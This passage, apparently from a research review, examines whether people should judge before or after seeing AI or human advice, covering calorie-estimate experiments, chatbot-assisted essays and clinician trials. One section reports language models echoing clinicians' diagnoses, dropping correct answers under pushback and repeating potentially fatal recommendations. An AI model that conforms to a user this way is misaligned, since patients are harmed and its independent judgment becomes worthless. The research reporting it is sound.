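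This seems to contradict Koehler and Beauregard, whose students trusted advice more when they saw it early. The choice of advice may explain the difference. Many independent guesses fall near the median, so people who guess first will often find that they nearly agree with it. Koehler and Beauregard used individual students' dates as advice, and these were typically about 50 years away from independent guesses. Their students may also have known too little about many of the events to find a reason to move away from the advice.

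Another experiment, with 1,232 participants, compared the accuracy of the two orders and included bad advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw bad advice before guessing stayed too close to it, while those who guessed first were less influenced by it. When the advice was good, people who saw it first lost accuracy by moving away from it. Guessing first was therefore more accurate overall, according to the Association for Psychological Science, although both groups did better than people without advice.

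### What decides which effect wins

Committing first keeps a person's judgment independent, but people then favour that judgment over the advice. How much accuracy they lose by favouring it depends on how many other opinions are available. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's data, a single opinion had an average error of 91.2 calories. Averaging it with a second reduced the error by 17.1, but going from five opinions to six reduced it by only 3.6. With five advisers, people lose little accuracy by leaving out their own view and a lot by favouring it heavily. With one adviser of similar skill, their own view is half of the evidence, so it is worth keeping independent.

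Several opinions also make a bad one easier to spot. In one set of guesses for the calories in an orange, 90, 84, 320, 140 and 50, the 320 stands out. Someone who sees only the 320 before thinking about oranges has nothing to compare it with. Advisers who share errors provide less protection. Tsuchiya and Baba gave people one, three or five AI advisers and found that strong agreement among the AIs led to over-reliance, and that a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

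An AI system is usually one adviser, but its answer may be worth more than one person's. The advice in Logg and colleagues' first experiment was a single number that summarised 415 guesses. If an AI's answer is as good as that summary, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's result may be the better guide, even though the person sees only one number.

The quality of advice still matters when people answer first, because they judge advice partly by how far it is from their own answer. In Rader and colleagues' experiments, people who had guessed first tended to ignore advice that was far from their guess. This protects them when the adviser is wrong, but it also makes them miss good advice when they need it most. They may respond better if they can ask for more opinions. In three experiments in *Seeking advice*, participants could consult as many advisers as they liked before revising their estimates. When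 advice was far from their first estimate, they consulted more advisers and eventually gave the advice more weight.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel acknowledge that judges are justified in favouring their own opinion when they know more than their advisers. The participants generally didn't know more than their advisers, since the advice came from similar people. An expert has more to lose from seeing a weak adviser's answer first, because it could distort a valuable independent judgment.

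Having people answer first can also fail to keep the adviser independent. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that people who include their own estimate when they ask for advice gain less from averaging it with the adviser's, because the two estimates then share errors. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) argues that people who have thought harder about a decision are more likely to reveal their conclusion to the adviser, because it comes to mind more readily. A physician who settles on a diagnosis first may therefore be more likely to include it in a prompt to a language model.

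### From calories to professional work

Judge-advisor experiments usually ask about calories, historical dates or distances between cities, according to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025). These questions have numerical answers, which researchers need to calculate the weight of advice, but people have nothing to examine and must answer from memory. A radiologist has an image to search, and the order of judgment and advice can change where they look and when they stop. Rader and colleagues used photographs, which is closer to the radiologist's task, and found that early advice led people to look for more cues. Their finding doesn't show whether a radiologist with a long list of X-rays would do the same.

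The use of students may be less of a problem than the tasks. Bailey and colleagues found no evidence that age, gender or a country's individualism affects how much weight people give advice. Professional experience could still matter, because Logg and colleagues found that experienced professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. All of these forecasters answered before seeing the advice, so we don't know whether another order would have helped them.

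People may also find it harder to abandon an answer at work, where colleagues may see it, than in these experiments. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's participants sat alone at a computer, earned money for accuracy and had no reputation to protect.

In many professional decisions, such as whether to operate, people also can't move part of the way towards the advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) in which people chose among three options. Those who had made an initial choice were worse at using other group members' opinions to improve their decisions.

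## Laboratory experiments with AI advice

In many laboratory experiments on AI advice, the "AI" is a script with planned mistakes, so researchers can choose how often it is wrong. Participants usually have something to examine, such as a photograph or a set of documents, whereas people in most judge-advisor experiments answered from memory. Few participants are experts, and most are members of the public who do the tasks online for a few dollars.

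### Reliance on wrong answers

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provided early evidence that thinking first reduces reliance on wrong AI answers. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement for it. A scripted AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrate.

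Each participant used two of several designs. In the concurrent designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared with the photograph. One think-first design had participants answer before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third let them reveal it by pressing a button.

| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Concurrent display | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
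| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The think-first designs cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people who used them still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The 48% combines all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell whether recording an answer does more than a half-minute wait. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

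Overall accuracy barely changed. People rejected more bad advice with the think-first designs, but they also seem to have rejected slightly more good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that people accepted its right answers about 72% of the time under concurrent display and 67% with the think-first designs.

The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, the think-first designs raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant difference.

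This experiment predates the spread of chatbots. Its AI was scripted, so it hasn't gone out of date the way a real one would, but people who now use chatbots every day might respond differently to the same screen.

### Order under time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested the order of human and AI judgment in a task where speed mattered. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules. The best medicine earned 1 point and an acceptable but inferior one earned half a point. The scripted AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it averaged 0.70 points.

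In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute shifts, with and without timers on the screen. The timer showed a suggested time of 60 seconds for each puzzle, and people in the human-first order got another 20 seconds to reconsider.

| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Accepted inferior or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no AI | 0.58 | 63 | – |
| No timer, concurrent display | 0.74 | 48 | 51% |
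| No timer, human-first order | 0.75 | 65 | 37% |
| Timer, no AI | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| Timer, concurrent display | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| Timer, human-first order | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |

Human-first order took 17 seconds longer per puzzle with or without the timer, a significant difference. In ten timed minutes, a person would finish about 15 puzzles with concurrent display and 11 in human-first order. At the scores in the table, they would earn about 11 points with concurrent display and 8 in human-first order, so concurrent display did better if the number of patients mattered as well as the quality of each decision.

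The comparison was flawed because people who had worked one timed shift stayed quick in the untimed ones. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without timers. Without timers, the two orders did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or over-reliance. With timers, people who saw the advice concurrently were faster and accepted more bad advice, but their accuracy again did not differ significantly. Each group had only about 46 people, so a modest difference in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

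As in the meal experiment, less over-reliance did not lead to better decisions overall. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that concurrent display is the better trade-off between accuracy and time when people are under pressure. But their scoring gave every wrong medicine a zero, so concurrent display would be a poor choice where one wrong answer is much worse than several slow ones.

They also found that people who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. Based on exploratory analyses, they suggest slowing down only those people, by having them answer before seeing the AI's advice. However, changing the order from case to case may increase over-reliance on concurrent advice. Another group was randomly given no AI, concurrent advice or advice after a first answer on each puzzle. Without timers, these people over-relied on concurrent advice more than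 people who got it on every puzzle.

Time pressure could raise or lower reliance on AI in experiments by Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), cited by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. The effect depended on the task and on which stage of the decision was rushed. For instance, a deadline on the first answer might leave someone with a guess they are willing to abandon, while a deadline on the revision might leave no time to read the advice.

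These comparisons use the broad count of over-reliance. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), cited in *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), instead used a cognitive model to infer "latent" reliance strategies, which researchers can't observe directly. A model like this could measure reliance in both orders on the same scale if its assumptions about people's unaided judgments are right.

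### Advice that is always right or always wrong

Hussein Keke and colleagues found that human-first order did substantially improve accuracy on two brain teasers. Their 130 participants faced the bat-and-ball puzzle and the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors. Each puzzle had five possible answers. People in two of the three groups could click ready-made prompts to see ChatGPT's prepared replies.

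People without AI got 33% of answers right, and people with concurrent display got 49%. In human-first order, people got 38% right on their first answer and 67% once they could consult ChatGPT. They could skip the first answer, but only one of their answers was missing.

The gap between 49% and 67% is less certain than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 34 percentage points, and the test didn't correct for comparing three groups. The researchers also removed 17 people whose accounts of using ChatGPT didn't match their clicks. Removing people for what they did after being assigned to a group can make the groups less comparable.

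A more basic problem is that the human-first group used the AI much more. Its 39 members opened 52 prompts (1.33 per person), while the 41 people under concurrent display opened 26 (0.63 per person). The human-first group scored 34 percentage points higher than the group that had no AI, and the concurrent group scored 16 points higher, which is about 25 points per prompt in both cases. This comparison is rough because the people who opened prompts may have differed from those who didn't, but it suggests that the human-first group's whole advantage could have come from reading more of ChatGPT's answers. Some of it could also have come from seeing each puzzle twice, because no group had a second attempt without AI.

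ChatGPT was always right, so the result shows that committing first can make people use good advice more, but not that it protects them from bad advice. If the replies had been wrong, the human-first group would have read more wrong replies.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested nearly the reverse situation. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a replication that used prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%.

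AI access also made people less accurate and more confident. In the second experiment, correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Paying for accuracy helped only a little in the third experiment, where some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before each question. With these payments, participants who had the AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same payments.

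In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as in concurrent display. Without payments for accuracy, people with AI declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people without it. Having to ask for advice in the earlier experiments had therefore offered little protection.

The researchers designed the questions to be an extreme case. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments measure how people respond to a wrong answer, and provide little evidence of how often a current system would give one.

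None of the groups answered in human-first order, so we don't know whether committing first would have kept more of the "I don't know" answers. It might not have, because someone who has recorded "I don't know" has no answer to defend, and the AI's answer doesn't contradict anything they believe. The provisional judgment would at least show that the final answer came from the AI alone, which might matter to a colleague reviewing the decision.

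### An AI summary before or after other evidence

The order in which people see AI output and other evidence can matter even when they have already given an opinion. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate four products sold on Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants first rated each product after reading the seller's description. They then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary, and rated the product again after each.

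In the study's statistical model, the AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews.

The product ratings have no correct answer, so we can't tell from the experiment which order led to better judgments. But recording an opinion first does not seem to limit the AI's influence much by itself. Everyone had recorded one before the AI summary appeared, and an early summary still moved it by almost a full point. That opinion was based on a seller's description, though, and it makes sense to revise it after learning about customers' experiences. A radiologist who has studied an X-ray has more reason to keep a first answer.

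Participants didn't always notice the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had shifted their judgments more. So asking people which source influenced them is a weak check on anchoring.

The finding that reviews could still change minds after an AI summary is encouraging for AI-first order, as long as people go on to read the original evidence. Participants in this study had to read the reviews, but people on a search page can stop at the summary. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see a summary are less likely to click on the links below it. The study's summaries were also more one-sided than real ones, because the researchers made positive and negative versions by reversing the judgments in Amazon's text.

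### Writing with a chatbot

In open-ended work, people can add the AI's ideas to their own instead of choosing between two answers. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city council members. A company that had contaminated the local water was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents that varied in relevance and reliability, and wrote an essay explaining whether to accept the offer.

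Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of the time, throughout, for the last third, or never. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a document's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

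| | Chatbot early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Documents recalled, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

The early and late groups make the cleanest comparison, because both had the chatbot for a third of the time. Early access led to better essays when people had 10 minutes, but late access did when they had 30. Zhi and colleagues call this a reversal, and they found strong statistical evidence that the effect of the chatbot's timing depended on how much time people had (p < 0.001).

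The pairwise comparisons support only half of the reversal. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot early or throughout scored significantly higher than people who got it late, but not significantly higher than people who never had it. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in essay score. The gap between 4.51 and 5.77 is about twice its standard error, which would be borderline if it were the only comparison, but it isn't significant after correcting for comparisons among all four groups. Zhi and colleagues write in their abstract that access from the start "impaired" performance when people had enough time, which is a stronger claim than these comparisons justify. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the difference as a trend.

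The recall results are even weaker evidence about order. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less than people who never had it. People with early access also remembered less than those who never had it, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and the early and late groups did not differ significantly. With 10 minutes, all four groups remembered about equally little.

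There is better evidence on how much extra time helped. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 raised the average score by 3.9 points in the late group, by 3.0 among people who never had the chatbot, and by 1.2 among people who had it throughout. The early group's gain of 0.7 points was not statistically significant.

With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout received 6.7 valid arguments from it on average but included only 4.4 in their essays, so a shortage of ideas doesn't explain the small gains. The late group received 3.7 and wrote 5.3. The difference was in the arguments people found for themselves. Compared with the 10-minute groups, the late group had 1.8 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't mentioned, while people with access throughout had only 0.07 more. People with access throughout also opened fewer documents while writing, 2.4 on average against 3.6 for people who never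 had the chatbot. This looks like the reduced effort predicted by Chen and colleagues' model, in which a doctor stops running tests once an AI has given an answer.

With 30 minutes, late access to the chatbot made essays more balanced, though it didn't raise their scores above those of people who worked alone. The average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.4 in the late group and 4.4 without the chatbot, a significant difference. The eight people who had written only arguments against the offer before the chatbot became available then added an average of 2.2 arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

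When participants had 10 minutes, late access to the chatbot came too late to be useful. The late group had to work alone for almost seven minutes, and 38% of them said afterwards that they had made little or no use of the chatbot.

The late condition resembles human-first order, except that participants had an unfinished essay instead of a complete judgment when the chatbot appeared. The early condition is only roughly AI-first, since people could open the documents before asking the chatbot anything. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a current model might produce a good essay from a single request. Zhi and colleagues never saw their chatbot misrepresent a document in testing, so this experiment, like the one with brain teasers, doesn't test how people handle bad advice.

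Zhi and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments in which people also did better when they started without AI. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found in *Math education with large language models* that a language model's explanations improved students' test results most when students had first attempted the practice problems. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Timing Matters* that writers who used a language model throughout the task had less original ideas than writers who used it only in the second half.

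Participants in both experiments had enough time, and Zhi and colleagues suspect that a tight deadline would remove the advantage. The outcomes also differ from the accuracy of a joint decision. A test after practice measures what a student has learned, so seeing the AI's answer first could improve the student's answers during practice and still leave the student worse prepared. Original ideas are valuable partly because they differ from the AI's, but a person gains nothing by differing from an AI that is right about a factual question.

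### Why the results differ

How much the think-first designs help depends largely on how often the AI is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* distinguishes people's general tendency to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. Both seem to have changed in the meal experiment. By the estimates above, people using the think-first designs accepted the AI's right answers about 5 percentage points less often and its wrong answers 16 points less often. Their accuracy therefore fell by about 5 points when the AI was right and rose by 19 points when it was wrong.

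Those two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 79% of the time. The scripted AI was right 75% of the time, which is close enough to explain why overall accuracy hardly changed. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the think-first designs would have lowered accuracy from about 69% to 65%. People would probably trust a more accurate AI more, and the 5-point loss is inferred from averages, so the 79% break-even point is only a rough estimate. But the 2021 evidence that thinking first reduces over-reliance doesn't show that it improves decisions made with a much better AI.

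The quality of the first answer also matters. Without AI, people identified the right ingredient in 49% of the meals where the AI would have been wrong, so they had many correct judgments to protect. In the brain-teaser experiment, 62% of first answers were wrong, and committing helped mainly by leading people to look for help. For obscure film details, people without AI were right about 28% of the time, and the judgment most worth protecting was often "I don't know".

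The drawbacks of a first attempt without AI depend on the time available. In the alien puzzles, human-first order added 17 seconds to a task of about 40 seconds, with no measurable loss of accuracy per puzzle. In the 10-minute essays, working alone first took two-thirds of the available time, and the essays were worse. With 30 minutes, the same two-thirds gave people 20 minutes to read the documents and develop their own arguments. A deadline that allows a quick judgment of "nodule" or "no nodule" may therefore be far too short for a written assessment.

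The form of the answer also affects how a person can respond to a disagreement with the AI. In a choice task they have to give up one of the two answers, so strong attachment to their first answer can lead to a wrong decision. A writer can keep an argument and add the AI's objection next to it, as in the eight late additions to one-sided essays. Committing first probably carries less risk of advice discounting in writing, where the main danger is running out of time before the AI's contribution arrives.

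## Experiments with clinicians

Clinicians have more to lose from anchoring on an AI than lay participants do, and their experience may also make them slower to accept a correction. Two experiments, one with physicians (Everett and colleagues) and one with veterinary radiologists (Fogliato and colleagues), assigned participants to different orders and compared their accuracy. Other studies used a single order but show how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice.

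### Physicians and a language model

Everett and colleagues ran their trial in the winter of 2024–25 with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases drawn from real patients. The AI was GPT-4, now an old system, with a long custom prompt. It listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, and could compare its analysis with the physician's.

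In the AI-first group, 27 physicians had the AI from the start. In the human-first group, 43 physicians worked with ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google and recorded their answers. They then pasted the case and those answers into the AI, read its output and could revise. Graders who didn't know the source of an answer scored it out of 19 points. They gave up to 15 points for naming three plausible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, and up to 4 for the final diagnosis and next steps, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of the diagnoses were right.

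| | Answers scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 146 | 75% |
| Physicians, human-first order | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians, AI-first order | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The paper gives the AI's score alone as 90% in the abstract, which is the median (89.5%) rounded up, and as 87% in the results, which is the mean. The physicians' scores are means, so 87% is the right comparison. Physicians closed about 7 points of their 12-point gap to the AI when they answered first, and about 10 points when they saw the AI's answer first. Neither group did better than the AI alone.

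The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of human-first order to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first order. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The result makes a large advantage for human-first order unlikely, but AI-first order may still have a useful advantage.

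The AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of four. This is the strongest result in favour of AI-first order from either experiment, because those parts of the answer matter most to a patient. The two groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

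This result is also less certain than the interval suggests. It was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers used a t-test on individual cases. Unlike the model used for their main result, this test doesn't account for each physician contributing several cases, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. They also randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians rather than individuals, which may explain why the groups were so unequal. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center supplied 56% of the AI-first group and 35% of the other, and with only 27 physicians in the smaller group, such differences could affect the scores.

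The 75% baseline comes from the human-first group's provisional judgments. These could understate unaided skill, but there is little sign that they did. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians with ordinary resources had a median score of 74% on the same vignettes.

That earlier trial also found no significant benefit from giving physicians an ordinary chatbot, although the chatbot alone scored a median of 92%. Everett and colleagues attribute their trial's better result to the custom prompt, which made the AI compare its analysis with the physician's. If they are right, the design of the exchange mattered more than whether the physician or the AI answered first. Greater familiarity with AI could also explain part of the improvement, because 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

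The AI sometimes made physicians' answers worse. When physicians answered before consulting the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12. There is no equivalent count for physicians who saw the AI's answer first, and it may have led some of them away from a correct diagnosis before they wrote anything down.

### When the AI anchors on the physician

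Human-first order can also distort the AI's answer. The custom prompt told the AI to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's input, but the physician's answers were in the same message as the case. Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI's supposedly independent list often resembled the physician's, so they compared 29 encounters from each group. In the human-first group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of encounters. To estimate how much overlap to expect by chance, they用 the AI-first group, where the AI had produced its list without any physician's answers. Those lists contained all three diagnoses from a human-first physician in 3% of encounters. For next steps, the figures were 52% in the human-first group and 24% in the AI-first group.

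This is *reverse anchoring*, in which the AI's answer moves towards the human's. It happens because a language model generates its answer from all the text it has received, including any text it was told to disregard. Training can make this worse, because people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them.

The evidence from the trial is limited because the researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the transcripts, and the 58 encounters covered only two of the six vignettes. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed it up with a much larger set of simulations. They ran 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each configuration analysed every case 20 times alone, 20 times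 with an expert's diagnoses and next steps in the prompt, and 20 times with a flawed answer that left out the correct diagnosis. The prompt included an instruction not to copy the clinician.

When the prompt included the expert's answer, the share of lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The share that included the correct diagnosis also rose, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Much of that gain could come from copying, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis.

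The flawed answers reduced the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, which is from the same family as the AI in the physician trial, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant loss. The flawed answers also recommended harmful next steps. Of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Newer models may therefore be much less prone to reverse anchoring than the one physicians used in the trial, but models differ widely, and a hospital can't assume that its own is resistant.

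A system can prevent reverse anchoring by running the AI *blind*:

1. When the physician opens the case, the software sends the AI the case alone and stores its answer out of sight.
2. The physician works on the case and records a provisional judgment.
3. The software shows the stored answer, unchanged, next to the physician's.
4. If the physician wants a comparison, a separate request gives the AI both answers, and the software labels the result as a comparison rather than as a second independent opinion.

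This keeps both judgments independent and lets the AI work while the physician is busy with the case. Lopez and colleagues similarly recommend that, for models that conform easily, the AI's list be obtained before any human reasoning is entered. They call this a "model-first" workflow, but the physician can still commit to an answer before reading the AI's list.

Lopez and colleagues warn that echoing may persist even in workflows that keep the two analyses separate. Their simulations put the clinician's answer in the model's prompt, so they can't show that echoing happens when the model hasn't seen that answer. The warning does apply to the comparison in step 4. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one in 97% of runs. GPT-5 with reasoning did so in only 6–7% of runs, but it accepted valid corrections in only 26–28%. Storing the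 AI's first answer preserves it even if the AI gives way in a later discussion.

Blinding can also fail when the medical record contains another clinician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues had to remove the clinicians' reasoning from the published cases before testing the models alone. A hospital that gives an AI a patient's whole chart may pass on a clinician's suspicion of lupus along with the blood results.

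Reverse anchoring also makes the two orders in the physician trial harder to compare. Physicians in human-first order received advice that the AI had partly adapted to their own answers, so they had less to learn from it, and any agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. This is the illusion of confirmation that Koehler and Beauregard found in people, except that here the AI had moved towards the physician. If the AI had not seen the physicians' answers, human-first order might have scored higher than 82%, but we can't tell from the trial by how much.

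### Veterinary radiologists and an image-reading AI

In the older experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, eleven veterinary radiologists saw each X-ray together with the AI's estimates, while eight others recorded provisional judgments before seeing the estimates. They checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. The AI, which averaged the predictions of eight neural networks, predates the current generation of systems, but the results are still useful because its accuracy relative to the radiologists is known.

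When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists marked it as present 71% of the time under concurrent display and 65% of the time in human-first order. The difference was significant at the study's threshold of 0.1 but not at the usual 0.05. Overall accuracy was 91% under concurrent display, 90% in human-first order and 94% for the AI alone. Because so few of the findings were present, these figures mostly reflect how well absent findings were judged. The AI did better mainly by raising fewer false alarms, wrongly marking 6% of absent findings compared with 8% and 9% for the two groups of readers. It missed slightly more of the findings that were present, 18% compared with 16% and 17%.

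The order had a clearer effect when the researchers analyzed right and wrong advice separately. They did this only for findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, so that the labels would be reliable.

| | Concurrent display | Human-first order |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | | |
| Accuracy | 96% | 94% |
| Absent findings marked as present | 4% | 6% |
| Present findings missed | 11% | 8% |
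| **AI wrong** | | |
| Accuracy | 62% | 66% |
| Absent findings marked as present | 41% | 36% |
| Present findings missed | 27% | 25% |

Concurrent display raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 points when the AI was wrong. If those figures are correct, concurrent display improves overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right far more often than that. The gain came from fewer false alarms. Readers with concurrent display missed more of the findings the AI had correctly flagged, which a simple account of anchoring doesn't predict. With so few readers, most of these differences could be due to chance. For instance, the standard errors on the 62% and 66% are 2 and 4 points.

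There is better evidence that readers were responding to the AI's flag itself, a red triangle that marked estimates of 60% or more. Under concurrent display, readers marked 20% of findings the AI had rated just below this level (55–59%) and 48% of those just above it (60–65%). In human-first order, the shares were 25% and 40%. A finding rated at 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one rated at 59%, so a 28-point jump is hard to justify. The 15-point jump in human-first order suggests that findings above the line were also somewhat easier to see. The 13-point difference between the jumps is a rough estimate of how much more influence the triangle had when readers saw it from the start.

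The effect was weaker for flagged findings that needed immediate care, where mistakes would have been most serious. Readers agreed with the AI on these findings 67% of the time under concurrent display and 65% in human-first order, compared with 76% and 65% for other flagged findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the readers put more effort into the critical findings. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If the result holds, concurrent display may be less risky than one would conclude from the averages.

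Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates from the start also agreed more with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.55 under concurrent display and 0.49 in human-first order. Some of this agreement came from seeing the same AI's estimates, so a colleague who has also used that AI under concurrent display is less able to catch its mistakes.

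On the other hand, radiologists with concurrent display seemed more willing to ask for help when they disagreed with the AI. When they had marked a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in human-first order. This is only suggestive, because the standard errors are 7 and 6 points and some readers never asked for a second opinion. A possible explanation is that readers who have already recorded an answer treat the missing flag as the AI's mistake, while those who are still deciding take it as a reason to doubt the finding.

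In both experiments, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who saw its output earlier scored slightly higher on average. The theory predicts this when an order makes users more likely to accept advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. Neither experiment tested a weak AI. Everett and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues on the timing of AI advice in diagnosis as further evidence of anchoring when the AI's answer comes first.

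### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test may fail if there are too few. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated this percentage in 20 images without help. Two weeks later, they estimated it again for the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen (concurrent display). Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

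The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The aided round always came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The results look worse when we count decisions. One common genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that line can send a patient's sample to a test that won't work. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert crossed the line to agree with the AI. The AI was wrong in 38 of those cases (about 7% of all aided estimates) and right in 29, so following it in these cases did more harm than good, even though the average error fell. Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who first estimated 26% might have said 24% two weeks later anyway. A group that made both estimates without help would have shown how often this happens.

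The countdown didn't increase the number of harmful changes, but it made them larger. In those 38 cases, the average error was 19 points without the countdown and 28 with it. The experts also gave the AI's advice more weight when they were short of time (0.48, compared with 0.41). More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which protected them from its mistakes but may also have led them to disregard some of its good advice.

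Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice do not always discount that advice, and can give it substantial weight. The same paper cites a study by Pálfi and colleagues (2022) of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help. Their average weight of advice was 0.54, higher than the 0.37 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice with no sign of its quality. However, the veterinary radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds.

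Mammography provides stronger evidence of harm from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists with different amounts of experience an AI's suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Wrong suggestions could impair radiologists at every level of expertise, according to The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Decision Support Systems for Mammography*. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging points out that the study had no comparison with reading without AI. It can therefore show that wrong suggestions are worse than right ones, but not whether the radiologists would have done better with no suggestions. It also wasn't designed to compare judging before seeing the AI's suggestion with judging after, so it can't show whether making a provisional judgment first would have protected them.

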